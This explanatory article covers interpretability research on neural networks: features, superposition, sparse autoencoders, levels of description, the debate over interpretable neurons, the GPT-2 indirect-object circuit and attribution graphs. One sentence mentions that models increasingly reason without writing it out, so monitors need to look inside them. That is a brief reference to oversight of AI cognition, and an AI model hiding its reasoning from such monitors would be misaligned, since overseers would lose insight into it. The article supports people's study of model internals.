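# Inner interpretability: building and testing theories of how a neural network works inside

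## What a theory of a network's insides claims, and why it is hard to check

Inner interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains how a trained neural network behaves in terms of the parts and computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Developers write the training process but not the procedure that the network ends up with. In most cases they do not know what that procedure is, and finding out requires examining the inside of the network.

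A network can solve a task in a way that people don't expect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a method built on Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers recognised the method only afterwards. The review also mentions image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Those classifiers would have scored well on more photographs of the same sort, which is one reason to look inside a network.

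### The parts of a network

A language model is a network that continues text, such as "The capital of France is". It first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smallest unit in a layer is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that neurons and other parts of the network produce are called activations, and they change with the input.

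Most current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two kinds of machinery. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so that the last position, where the answer has to appear, can pick up something from "France". A block of neurons known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately and often supplies associated facts. Neither overwrites what it receives. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every head and every MLP computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If one leaves out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after n layers is a plain sum:

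hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the starting vector, a₁ is the combined output of the first layer's attention heads, m₁ is the output of that layer's MLP, and later terms follow the same pattern. The model uses the final vector at the last position to calculate a score for every possible next token, and "Paris" should score highest. The sum makes transformers attractive to analyze because it gives each component a separate contribution. However, each term depends on the terms before it, so a change to a₁ can alter everything that follows.

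Early studies of image networks found some neurons that each had a single meaning, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads have the same problem. To work out what activations represent, researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The network often represents it as a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Papers also use "feature" for the direction itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping the two senses apart by using the philosophers' terms "content" for the property and "vehicle" for the direction.

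The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, but a network can use five if a little interference between them does no harm. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for vastly more directions that are almost perpendicular. Each neuron then helps represent many features. This remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

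A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The best-known example continues the sequence ABABA with B. Some attention heads locate an earlier A, others attend to the token that came after it, and that token becomes the likely next one. Researchers call the heads in this circuit induction heads.

Researchers in this field often use four tools. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it. A probe may also fail only because it is too simple.

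A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many entries at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each entry most strongly and infer which feature it stands for.

Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting its output to zero or to an average. If one neuron alone detects dogs, ablating it should make the network worse at recognising dogs. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run. For example, researchers run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save one activation, insert it into a run on "The capital of France is", and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.

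### An umbrella term and a disputed one

The name "inner interpretability" comes from Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), whose survey *Toward Transparent AI* reviewed more than 300 works. They used it for methods of understanding a network's internal structures and representations, rather than its data, its inputs and outputs, or the model as a whole. They sorted these methods by whether they explain weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, adopted the name and narrowed it to work on how inner mechanisms give rise to a model's capabilities. This excludes research that traces behaviour to properties of the input or the training data, such as heat maps of the pixels that influenced a classifier or searches for the training documents behind an answer.

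"Mechanistic interpretability" is the better-known term and much harder to define. Chris Olah coined it, and it first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image networks. Olah wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from those pixel heat maps, which were attracting considerable scepticism at the time. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), who tell this history in *Mechanistic?*, count four meanings the term has had since. The narrowest is research that discovers causal mechanisms between input and output. The others are any inspection of a model's internals, any work from the community that formed around Olah's programme, and interpretability research of every kind.

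The disagreement is partly a quarrel between communities, but the definitions also set different standards of evidence. Räuker and colleagues count an ordinary probe as inner interpretability. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the internals and also makes a causal claim by intervening on them, so a probe qualifies once researchers manipulate the direction it found. The account of induction heads meets that standard, but not the stricter one that Saphra and Wiegreffe report some researchers hold, which requires the complete causal pathway from input to output. The account does not explain how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern or how it gets from the attended token to the prediction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also uses a strict definition, which requires falsifiable explanations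 of the process from end to end.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) offers a workable definition of mechanistic interpretability as the part of inner interpretability that translates a network's computations into algorithms people can follow. Vilas and colleagues prefer to avoid the term. When they use it, they mean a bottom-up school that starts from the smallest components without a prior theory, and they find it confusing because researchers who start from a theory also study mechanisms.

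The word "inner" also has a weakness, because it suggests a contrast with behavioural research. Williams and colleagues object to that contrast because behaviour is what researchers are trying to explain, and a model's pattern of errors helps them narrow down the candidate mechanisms. They are right about how the work proceeds, but the word is still useful if it describes where the explanation lies without restricting where the evidence comes from.

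### What a complete explanation contains

Philosophers of science developed a standard account of mechanisms from work on biology and neuroscience, and most of the researchers covered here borrow it. A mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. To explain a network's behaviour, researchers therefore have to name the parts involved, state what each one does, and describe which part feeds which and in what order. They usually express the activities as the steps of an algorithm, so they must also map each step to a place in the network.

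Vilas and colleagues use the recall of facts as an example. Their candidate algorithm starts from an incomplete fact, (France, capital, ?). One step raises the scores of everything associated with France, which might include Paris, wine and the euro. Another raises the scores of everything associated with capitals, such as Paris, Rome and Lima, and a third does the same for the two cues together. The algorithm then combines the scores and returns the highest, which is Paris. Many kinds of machine could follow this procedure, so on its own it makes no claim about a transformer's weights that a measurement could contradict. The mapping adds such claims by assigning the score-raising to an MLP layer, where one vector in the first weight matrix responds to "France" and a partner vector in the second promotes the associated words.

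Much published work stops well before this point. Researchers ablate or patch parts of a model, find that certain MLP layers affect the recall of facts, and present the finding as the mechanism. Vilas and colleagues call such explanations incomplete because they identify where the model does something but not what operation it performs there. Ordinary vocabulary can hide this omission. "This layer encodes the capital" sounds like a description of what the layer does, but "encodes", like "represents" or "produces", can be a filler term used in place of that description.

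This gap matters in practice when researchers try to edit a model. Hase and colleagues studied a GPT model and showed that knowing which layers carry a fact is a poor guide to editing it, because changing those layers may not change the fact effectively. Vilas and colleagues suspect that earlier work was wrong about which operation the layers perform. Other explanations are possible, but under any of them, the editors learned less from knowing that the layers matter than they supposed.

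Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, divide the shortfall into separate inferences and show that brain researchers had trouble with each one first. One is the inference that a system uses information because the information is present in it. Experimenters can read the category of an object a person sees from signals across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

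It is also hard to infer a component's causal role from evidence that it is causally relevant. When researchers briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch, singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, singing worsens for a time and then recovers. The sudden silencing disturbed circuits downstream, so its effect overstated the region's own contribution. In language models, ablating an attention head can instead understate its importance, because later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

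Even a correct list of what each part does may not show how the parts work together. Mice waiting to make a movement show preparatory activity in both halves of a motor-planning area. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Hu and colleagues conclude that either half can hold the plan and that the link between them lets one restore the other. An experimenter who had silenced only one half could easily have decided that the area was unnecessary.

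An incomplete explanation can still be useful, as long as it isn't mistaken for a complete one. Vilas and colleagues defend what philosophers call mechanistic sketches, accounts with gaps in them, as useful steps in a longer programme, and they think research on factual recall has progressed this way. Even a complete explanation has to simplify, because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe observe, one that followed every causal pathway would be too cumbersome to help anybody.

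### Full access and no answer key

Neural networks seem like they should be the easiest complex systems to explain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists the advantages of studying them over studying brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and can return to the same network later to record more. They can inspect every connection and its strength, whereas even a complete map of a brain's wiring would not give neuroscientists the strengths. They can also ablate any neuron, set it to any value, or rewrite the weights around it.

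A neural network can also have a manageable number of distinct neurons. InceptionV1, an image classifier, reuses its weights so heavily that its early visual layers contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with some 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex. Researchers at different institutions can all examine the same neuron, such as the car detector labeled 4c:447.

Researchers still disagree about whether their explanations are correct. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing, and they consider evaluation one of the field's most pressing open problems.

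An experiment on a computer chip helps show why theories of a network's insides are hard to check even with full access to the network. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classical microprocessor. They chose the chip because engineers understand it at every level, whereas with a brain, they pointed out, nobody could evaluate whether the insights from such methods were sufficient or even correct. The methods found structure in the chip's activity but did not recover how it processes information. Researchers can experiment on a trained network as freely as on the chip, but, as with the brain, they have no agreed description to check their results against.

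A network's weights specify its behaviour in full, but a list of billions of numbers explains nothing to a human reader. Any explanation has to leave out most of the detail, and someone must then judge whether it kept the right things. Measurements give only limited help with that judgement. Hu and colleagues note that the results of activation patching can change depending on how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use to measure the effect. Some methods have detected structure where there was none. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that badly controlled probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from the representations of trained networks. Two different accounts of the same network can also both pass the tests that their authors set.

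Critics have drawn several conclusions from this, and five complaints recur in the literature:

- Interpretability methods can create a false sense of understanding, because they generate hypotheses and researchers, according to Räuker and colleagues, too often report these as conclusions.
- The findings generalise weakly, since many of the successes come from toy models, narrow tasks or examples that the researchers picked because they worked.
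- There may be no unique answer to find: sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations into different sets of features, and Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition.
- Practical gains have been scarce, a charge that *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) takes from Orgad and colleagues, who found that few results had led to concrete improvements in performance.
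- The field's goals are unclear, and without agreement on what it means to understand a network mechanistically, researchers risk choosing their questions to suit the tools at hand.

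## Stating the behaviour and choosing the level of description

An explanation of a neural network can go wrong before researchers look inside it, because they first have to decide what they are explaining and which units to explain it in, such as neurons, attention heads, whole layers or directions in activation space. A phrase like "the model knows capital cities" specifies neither. Vilas and colleagues give a procedure for making both decisions, adapted from the vision scientist David Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio.

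Marr and Poggio proposed in 1976 that any machine that processes information can be described at four nearly independent levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm it follows, the basic operations that carry out the algorithm, and the hardware. Later researchers dropped the level of basic operations. Vilas and colleagues restore it because they want a list of elementary operations to match against a network's parts. They describe factual recall in a language model at all four levels.

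### From a behaviour to a capacity

At the computational level, researchers specify what the system does, as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and why it does it. Vilas and colleagues define a fact as a triple:

F = (S, R, A)

S is a subject such as France, R is a relation such as "capital", and A is an attribute such as Paris. A fact domain D is a fixed set of these triples, for instance the facts of political geography. With the symbol ⊥ for a missing entry, the problem of factual recall in D is:

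- Input: an incomplete triple (S, R, ⊥) that corresponds to a complete fact in D.
- Output: a completion of that triple that belongs to D.

This definition settles several questions that "knows capital cities" leaves open. Any completion in D counts as correct, so a question about an official language of Switzerland can have several right answers. Recalling France from Paris is a different problem, because the subject is missing. An invented country falls outside the problem, so a model that makes up a capital for it has not failed at factual recall as defined. The definition also leaves out wording, although a real model may complete a fact under one phrasing and miss it under another. Vilas and colleagues expect researchers to refine such definitions as they go.

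Their answer to the "why" is that factual recall emerges because it is encouraged by settings where people expect truthful answers, such as a chatbot. That is probably too simple. A language model picks up most of its facts while it learns to predict text, and text repeats popular errors as well as truths, so a good predictor should sometimes predict the error. A domain D that contains only true triples would then misdescribe part of what training rewarded, and researchers might look for a fault in a recall mechanism that had worked normally.

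The same behaviour, such as giving the right answer, can come from different capacities. A capacity is the underlying ability to map a whole domain of inputs to the right outputs. Vilas and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels photographs of cats and dogs as animals. It may have formed an abstract representation of animals, or it may rely on what researchers call a shortcut, in this case backgrounds that happened to appear with animals in the training photographs.

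Factual recall could have shortcuts too. Suppose a model answered every question about a capital with the country's most famous city. It would be right about France and Japan but wrong about Australia and Turkey, and it would score well on a test with mostly easy countries. Anyone who then looked for where the model stores capitals would be looking for something it doesn't have. Researchers can distinguish the capacity from the shortcut by writing questions on which the two give different answers. Existing benchmarks are often inadequate for this because, as Vilas and colleagues note, many are named after a capacity (such as "language understanding") that they don't fully test.

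Theorists can also check mathematically whether a network could have a proposed capacity. The stated problem may be one that no computer can solve, that would take impossibly long, or that is beyond the network's architecture. If a transformer provably cannot solve it, the researcher has misidentified what the transformer is doing, even if its answers have fitted the description well so far.

### From the algorithm to the weights

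The score-raising algorithm for recalling facts, which Vilas and colleagues based on work by Chughtai and colleagues, has five steps when written out in full:

1. H₁ = AttributeBoost(S)
2. H₂ = AttributeBoost(S, R)
3. H₃ = AttributeBoost(R)
4. H = AttributeCombine(H₁, H₂, H₃)
5. A = AttributeMax(H)

AttributeBoost scores every word in a fixed vocabulary, and the last two steps merge the three lists and return the top word. Vilas and colleagues leave open how the merging works. If it is addition, a calculation with a three-word vocabulary and invented scores could look like this:

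| Cue | Paris | wine | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| France and capital together | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| capital | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 2 |

From "France" alone the algorithm would have answered "wine". Paris wins because all three lists favour it.

The model could solve the same problem with a very different algorithm, by storing complete triples in a table, looking up (France, capital) and reading off Paris. Correct answers don't show which algorithm the model uses, which is why Vilas and colleagues hold that nobody can work out the algorithm from the capacity alone. The two algorithms differ internally, because the third step above produces a list of capitals in general and the table contains no such list.

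AttributeBoost so far only names a result, and some operation in the network has to produce it. Vilas and colleagues use the term "primitives" for a network's elementary operations and representations. A good candidate for a primitive needs theoretical grounds, plenty of empirical support, and a form that the network could implement. Unlike the components that programmers specify in advance, such as activation functions, primitives can emerge during training. The same primitive may emerge in many models whose architectures and data favour similar solutions.

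For AttributeBoost they propose a key-value memory. This is a set of paired vectors in which the key detects a pattern in the input and the value supplies the associated information. An MLP layer has a suitable structure. If x is the vector that the layer reads at one position in the text, and one ignores some constants and the extra gates in recent designs, the layer computes

MLP(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + … + f(kₘ·x) vₘ

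Each key-value pair in this formula is one neuron. The keys k₁ to kₘ are the neurons' input weights, from the layer's first weight matrix, and the values v₁ to vₘ are their output weights, from the second. The product k₁·x is large when x points in the same direction as k₁, and f is the simple function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs. A key that matches "France" therefore switches on its value vector, and when the layer adds that vector to the residual stream, the scores of Paris, wine and the euro go up.

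The remaining level is the implementation, meaning where in the network this happens. Attention layers, like MLPs, can implement key-value memories in theory and in practice, so knowing the primitive narrows down the possible locations but doesn't identify one. One hypothesis is that MLPs in the middle layers extract the attributes of France at the position of the word "France". Another could be that the extraction happens in part of a layer or across several layers, since the useful way to divide a trained network may not match the way its programmers divided it.

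Findings at one level limit what researchers can propose at the others. The architecture rules out some computational problems, and the formula above rules out any primitive that a sum of that form cannot perform. Theory can also guide the search for parts. Neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech circuits were, but according to Vilas and colleagues, they understood the individual structures much better once theorists had proposed the computational steps. Theory can even change the unit that researchers study. They had long supposed that the brain must cut continuous speech into segments, and when they looked for that operation, they found it useful to ignore the wiring and study rhythmic activity across groups of neurons.

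These constraints only help if each level has its own evidence. If a researcher finds an influential MLP layer and then writes an algorithm to fit it, the two levels will agree, but this proves little.

### Starting from a theory or from the parts

Top-down researchers start with a representation or operation that people already understand and look for it in the network. Because several mechanisms can produce the same measurement, they may conclude that the network uses the one they were looking for when it actually uses another. Some published findings of this kind proved misleading because researchers had not tested their assumptions enough.

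The bottom-up programme associated with Chris Olah was meant to avoid this. Researchers start from the smallest components instead of a theory, observe and perturb each one, and build more abstract descriptions from what they find. Vilas and colleagues reply that this work also has assumptions, which are harder to examine because they are unstated. Researchers have to choose a component, a set of inputs and a behaviour to watch before they measure anything, and then have to put the results into words. They also tend to begin with small tasks in small networks, with no guarantee that their methods will work on large ones. Some theoretical work suggests that a search at the finest level of detail could be computationally infeasible in a large model.

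Neuroscience has tried a radical version of the bottom-up approach. Supporters of large brain-mapping efforts, such as the Human Connectome Project, expected a sufficiently detailed map of the brain's connections to lead to explanations of cognitive abilities. The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin judged that such projects "overpromised and underdelivered". Vilas and colleagues give two reasons. First, neural parts rarely match functions one to one. In one comparison of species, differences in wiring did not predict the activity of the circuits that generate rhythmic movement. Second, there were far too many things to examine exhaustively, so the mappers had to rely on preconceptions about where to look.

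The comparison with brain mapping is only partly fair to interpretability. Researchers have every weight of an artificial network and can repeat any experiment, so they will not lack data as brain mappers did. But better data would not make parts and functions match one to one. Vilas and colleagues recommend working down from functions and up from parts at the same time, which seems right as long as the theory makes claims that findings about the parts could contradict.

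Two prominent teams have recently moved away from full bottom-up explanation, largely for practical reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can help solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there used to aim to decompose models completely, but now prioritises safety applications and describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. For instance, models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them need to look inside. Urgency is a reason to do other work first, but it leaves open whether complete decomposition is possible.

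### The unit as a hypothesis

Within the implementation level, researchers still have to decide how finely to divide the network. Several published accounts of factual recall describe what whole attention and MLP blocks do, without mentioning neurons. According to Vilas and colleagues, people usually make this choice by following earlier studies, without examining what it commits them to. The choice can be wrong, as much of the field believes an earlier one was, so it is safer to treat it as a hypothesis.

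Researchers first used the neuron as the unit of description. Anthropic (2022) observed that some neurons map cleanly to features, but that this seemed rare in large language models. Superposition could explain why, and many researchers switched to directions in activation space, which they found with sparse autoencoders. Some hoped that these tools would recover a canonical set of units: a unique and complete list of features that do not break down further.

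Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so the team trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted entries from a larger one into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. Small dictionaries may simply run out of room, in which case a large enough one might still be complete.

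Their other experiment gives some reason to doubt that answer. They trained another sparse autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", to rebuild each learned direction in an existing autoencoder's dictionary from simpler pieces. Many features in the larger dictionary could be broken down into combinations of features from a smaller one. A larger dictionary therefore adds information, but it also adds combinations of features that a smaller dictionary lists separately, so enlarging it further is not guaranteed to reach the basic units.

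Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, conclude that if there is no canonical set of features, the decomposition is arbitrary and researchers cannot justify attributing behaviour to individual features. The experiments do not support a conclusion this strong, since two dictionaries can differ in part without either being arbitrary. It is hard to dispute their more modest point that earlier papers assumed, without saying so, that the dictionary matched the network's own units. Leask and colleagues themselves suggest either looking for units by another method or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

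The theory behind the dictionaries also has weaknesses. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings, where features are rare and uncorrelated. In real text, many features tend to occur together, such as mentions of France and mentions of Paris.

### The dispute over neurons

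In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that the field had been wrong to abandon neurons. He had worked with Olah at OpenAI on the studies that made polysemantic neurons famous, and he contends that he and others misread the evidence from them.

The most famous case was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), a news summary of the debate. He also withdraws his interpretation of a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah had thought the network stored the car feature in those neurons for later ones to read, but he has found nothing that reads that combination. He also knows of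 no other published circuit like it.

Cammarata attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's last layer to the model's architecture and to weak tools. When he added later architectural improvements without changing the model's size or training data, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than unrelated things, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons.

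His evidence from language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because each sign may have its own role. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes much of what looks like a mixture to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

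These numbers depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and the V-shape account shows why this matters. Someone who looks hard enough can nearly always find something in common between two things that excite the same neuron. The account becomes convincing only if it predicts new cases, such as that a bare V excites the neuron and that a cat's face with the V hidden does not.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran tests closer to this. The paper is a companion to the essay, with Cammarata among its authors, and it studies a model that uses only some of its blocks of neurons on each token. The researchers asked whether individual neurons lack identifiable roles, whether their roles are too varied for a short description, and whether descriptions fail to predict when they fire. Their results went against all three:

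- Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had a single role, or one role with far more causal weight than the rest.
- A second model, given only a written description of a neuron, could tell passages that made it fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Descriptions also allowed the researchers to write text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

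The last result is the most persuasive, because a description that only summarised known examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger examples. The 95% figure is less impressive, since random text is an easy comparison. A description of a Colorado neuron should have to distinguish passages about Colorado from passages about Utah. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

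Whether a neuron looks clean can also depend on whether one examines its inputs or its outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, so the neuron's key, in the terms of the key-value memory, looks confused. Its value is simple, because in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". Across the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

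Several researchers were unimpressed by the essay. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a top model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

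Potts made his remark before the companion paper came out, and the evidence on single neurons is now stronger than a "hunch". Hilton's objection is harder to answer, because a legible neuron is one part of a mechanism and an explanation also has to describe how the parts work together. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss within the same 2.9%. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Factual recall has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons behind a fact generally represent related concepts, but that making the model get the fact wrong usually requires changing many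 of them.

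## Proposing a mechanism and deriving predictions that could fail

Once researchers have stated a behaviour and chosen their units, they need a hypothesis about the mechanism and a test that could show it is wrong. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to a hypothesis, "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

### Two routes to a hypothesis

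The where-then-what route starts from a trained network and a set of inputs on which it shows the behaviour. Researchers first look for a circuit that gives nearly the same outputs as the whole network on those inputs, then ask what its parts do. A large model has too many possible circuits to try them all, so researchers usually measure how much each component matters and keep the ones that matter most. Turning the resulting list of parts into an algorithm takes human judgement, because someone has to decide, for example, what the inputs that activate a component most strongly have in common.

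The what-then-where route starts from a candidate algorithm with named intermediate steps, such as the score lists in the algorithm for factual recall. Researchers search the network for activations that match those steps. If the match is right, changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching activations in the network should lead to the same output. The result is a map from steps to places in the network, with a score for how well it holds. A computer can do most of the searching, but choosing the algorithm takes human judgement. Méloux and colleagues point out that nobody has a systematic way to choose, and that earlier researchers proposed a few candidates by hand.

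Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction between "reverse engineering" and "concept-based interpretability", although the latter often looks for single concepts instead of a whole algorithm. They also note that a hypothesis from reverse engineering can fail either because researchers misdescribed a part or because they divided the network into the wrong parts.

### The indirect-object circuit

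The best-known result of the where-then-what route is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects.

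Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model on the same task. The gap may come from how accuracy was measured, since a model can score "Mary" above "John" and still score some other word above both.

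Wang and colleagues picked this task partly because a simple algorithm solves it, so they didn't start without a theory:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

To find the heads responsible, they introduced path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They took one head's output from a run with three unrelated names and inserted it into the original run, but only along the direct route from that head to a chosen destination. They kept the other heads at their original values. If the logit difference fell, that route had been carrying information about the names.

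They began at the output and worked backwards. With the final scores as the destination, three heads stood out because they attended to "Mary" and copied it. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads and asked next what made them attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching led to four heads that read the second "John" and turned the name movers away from that name. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) in turn relied on heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

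| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
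| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads unexpectedly, when they removed all three name movers to check whether they had missed any copies and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They picked the eight heads that contributed most after the removal, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers, and one copies the subject, so the label covers several behaviours. The researchers call three other heads, one duplicate-token and two induction, "fuzzy" because their attention is so diffuse.

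The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any one of them after the first does little harm, but the model can't do the task when all of them are removed. The circuit of 26 heads therefore explains how information about names moves between positions, but not what the MLPs contribute.

### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues had to design experiments for each class of heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a newer method that can produce a candidate mechanism for a single prompt largely by calculation. It uses a replacement network called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

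On its own, the replacement is a rough copy. The largest one for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the errors back in and reuse the attention patterns of the original model. The outputs then match exactly, by construction. The direct effect of one feature on another also becomes a simple product:

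effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

A feature's total input is the sum of the effects that arrive at it. The attribution graph shows these effects as arrows leading from the prompt to the answer. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then read the remaining features, label them and group similar ones.

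Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, this was only a hypothesis about Claude. If it was correct, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones should change the answer. When the researchers did this, Claude answered "Sacramento". They had finalized the features' labels and groups before measuring the effects of any such intervention.

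A graph can also contradict what researchers expect. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that Claude, writing a rhyming couplet, chose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. But the graph for a couplet ending in "rabbit" contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had begun the second line. Suppressing those features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the last word, but only when the researchers did it at the line break.

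These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason is that the method takes attention patterns as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended there. A graph of the indirect-object circuit would have the same gap, since S-inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

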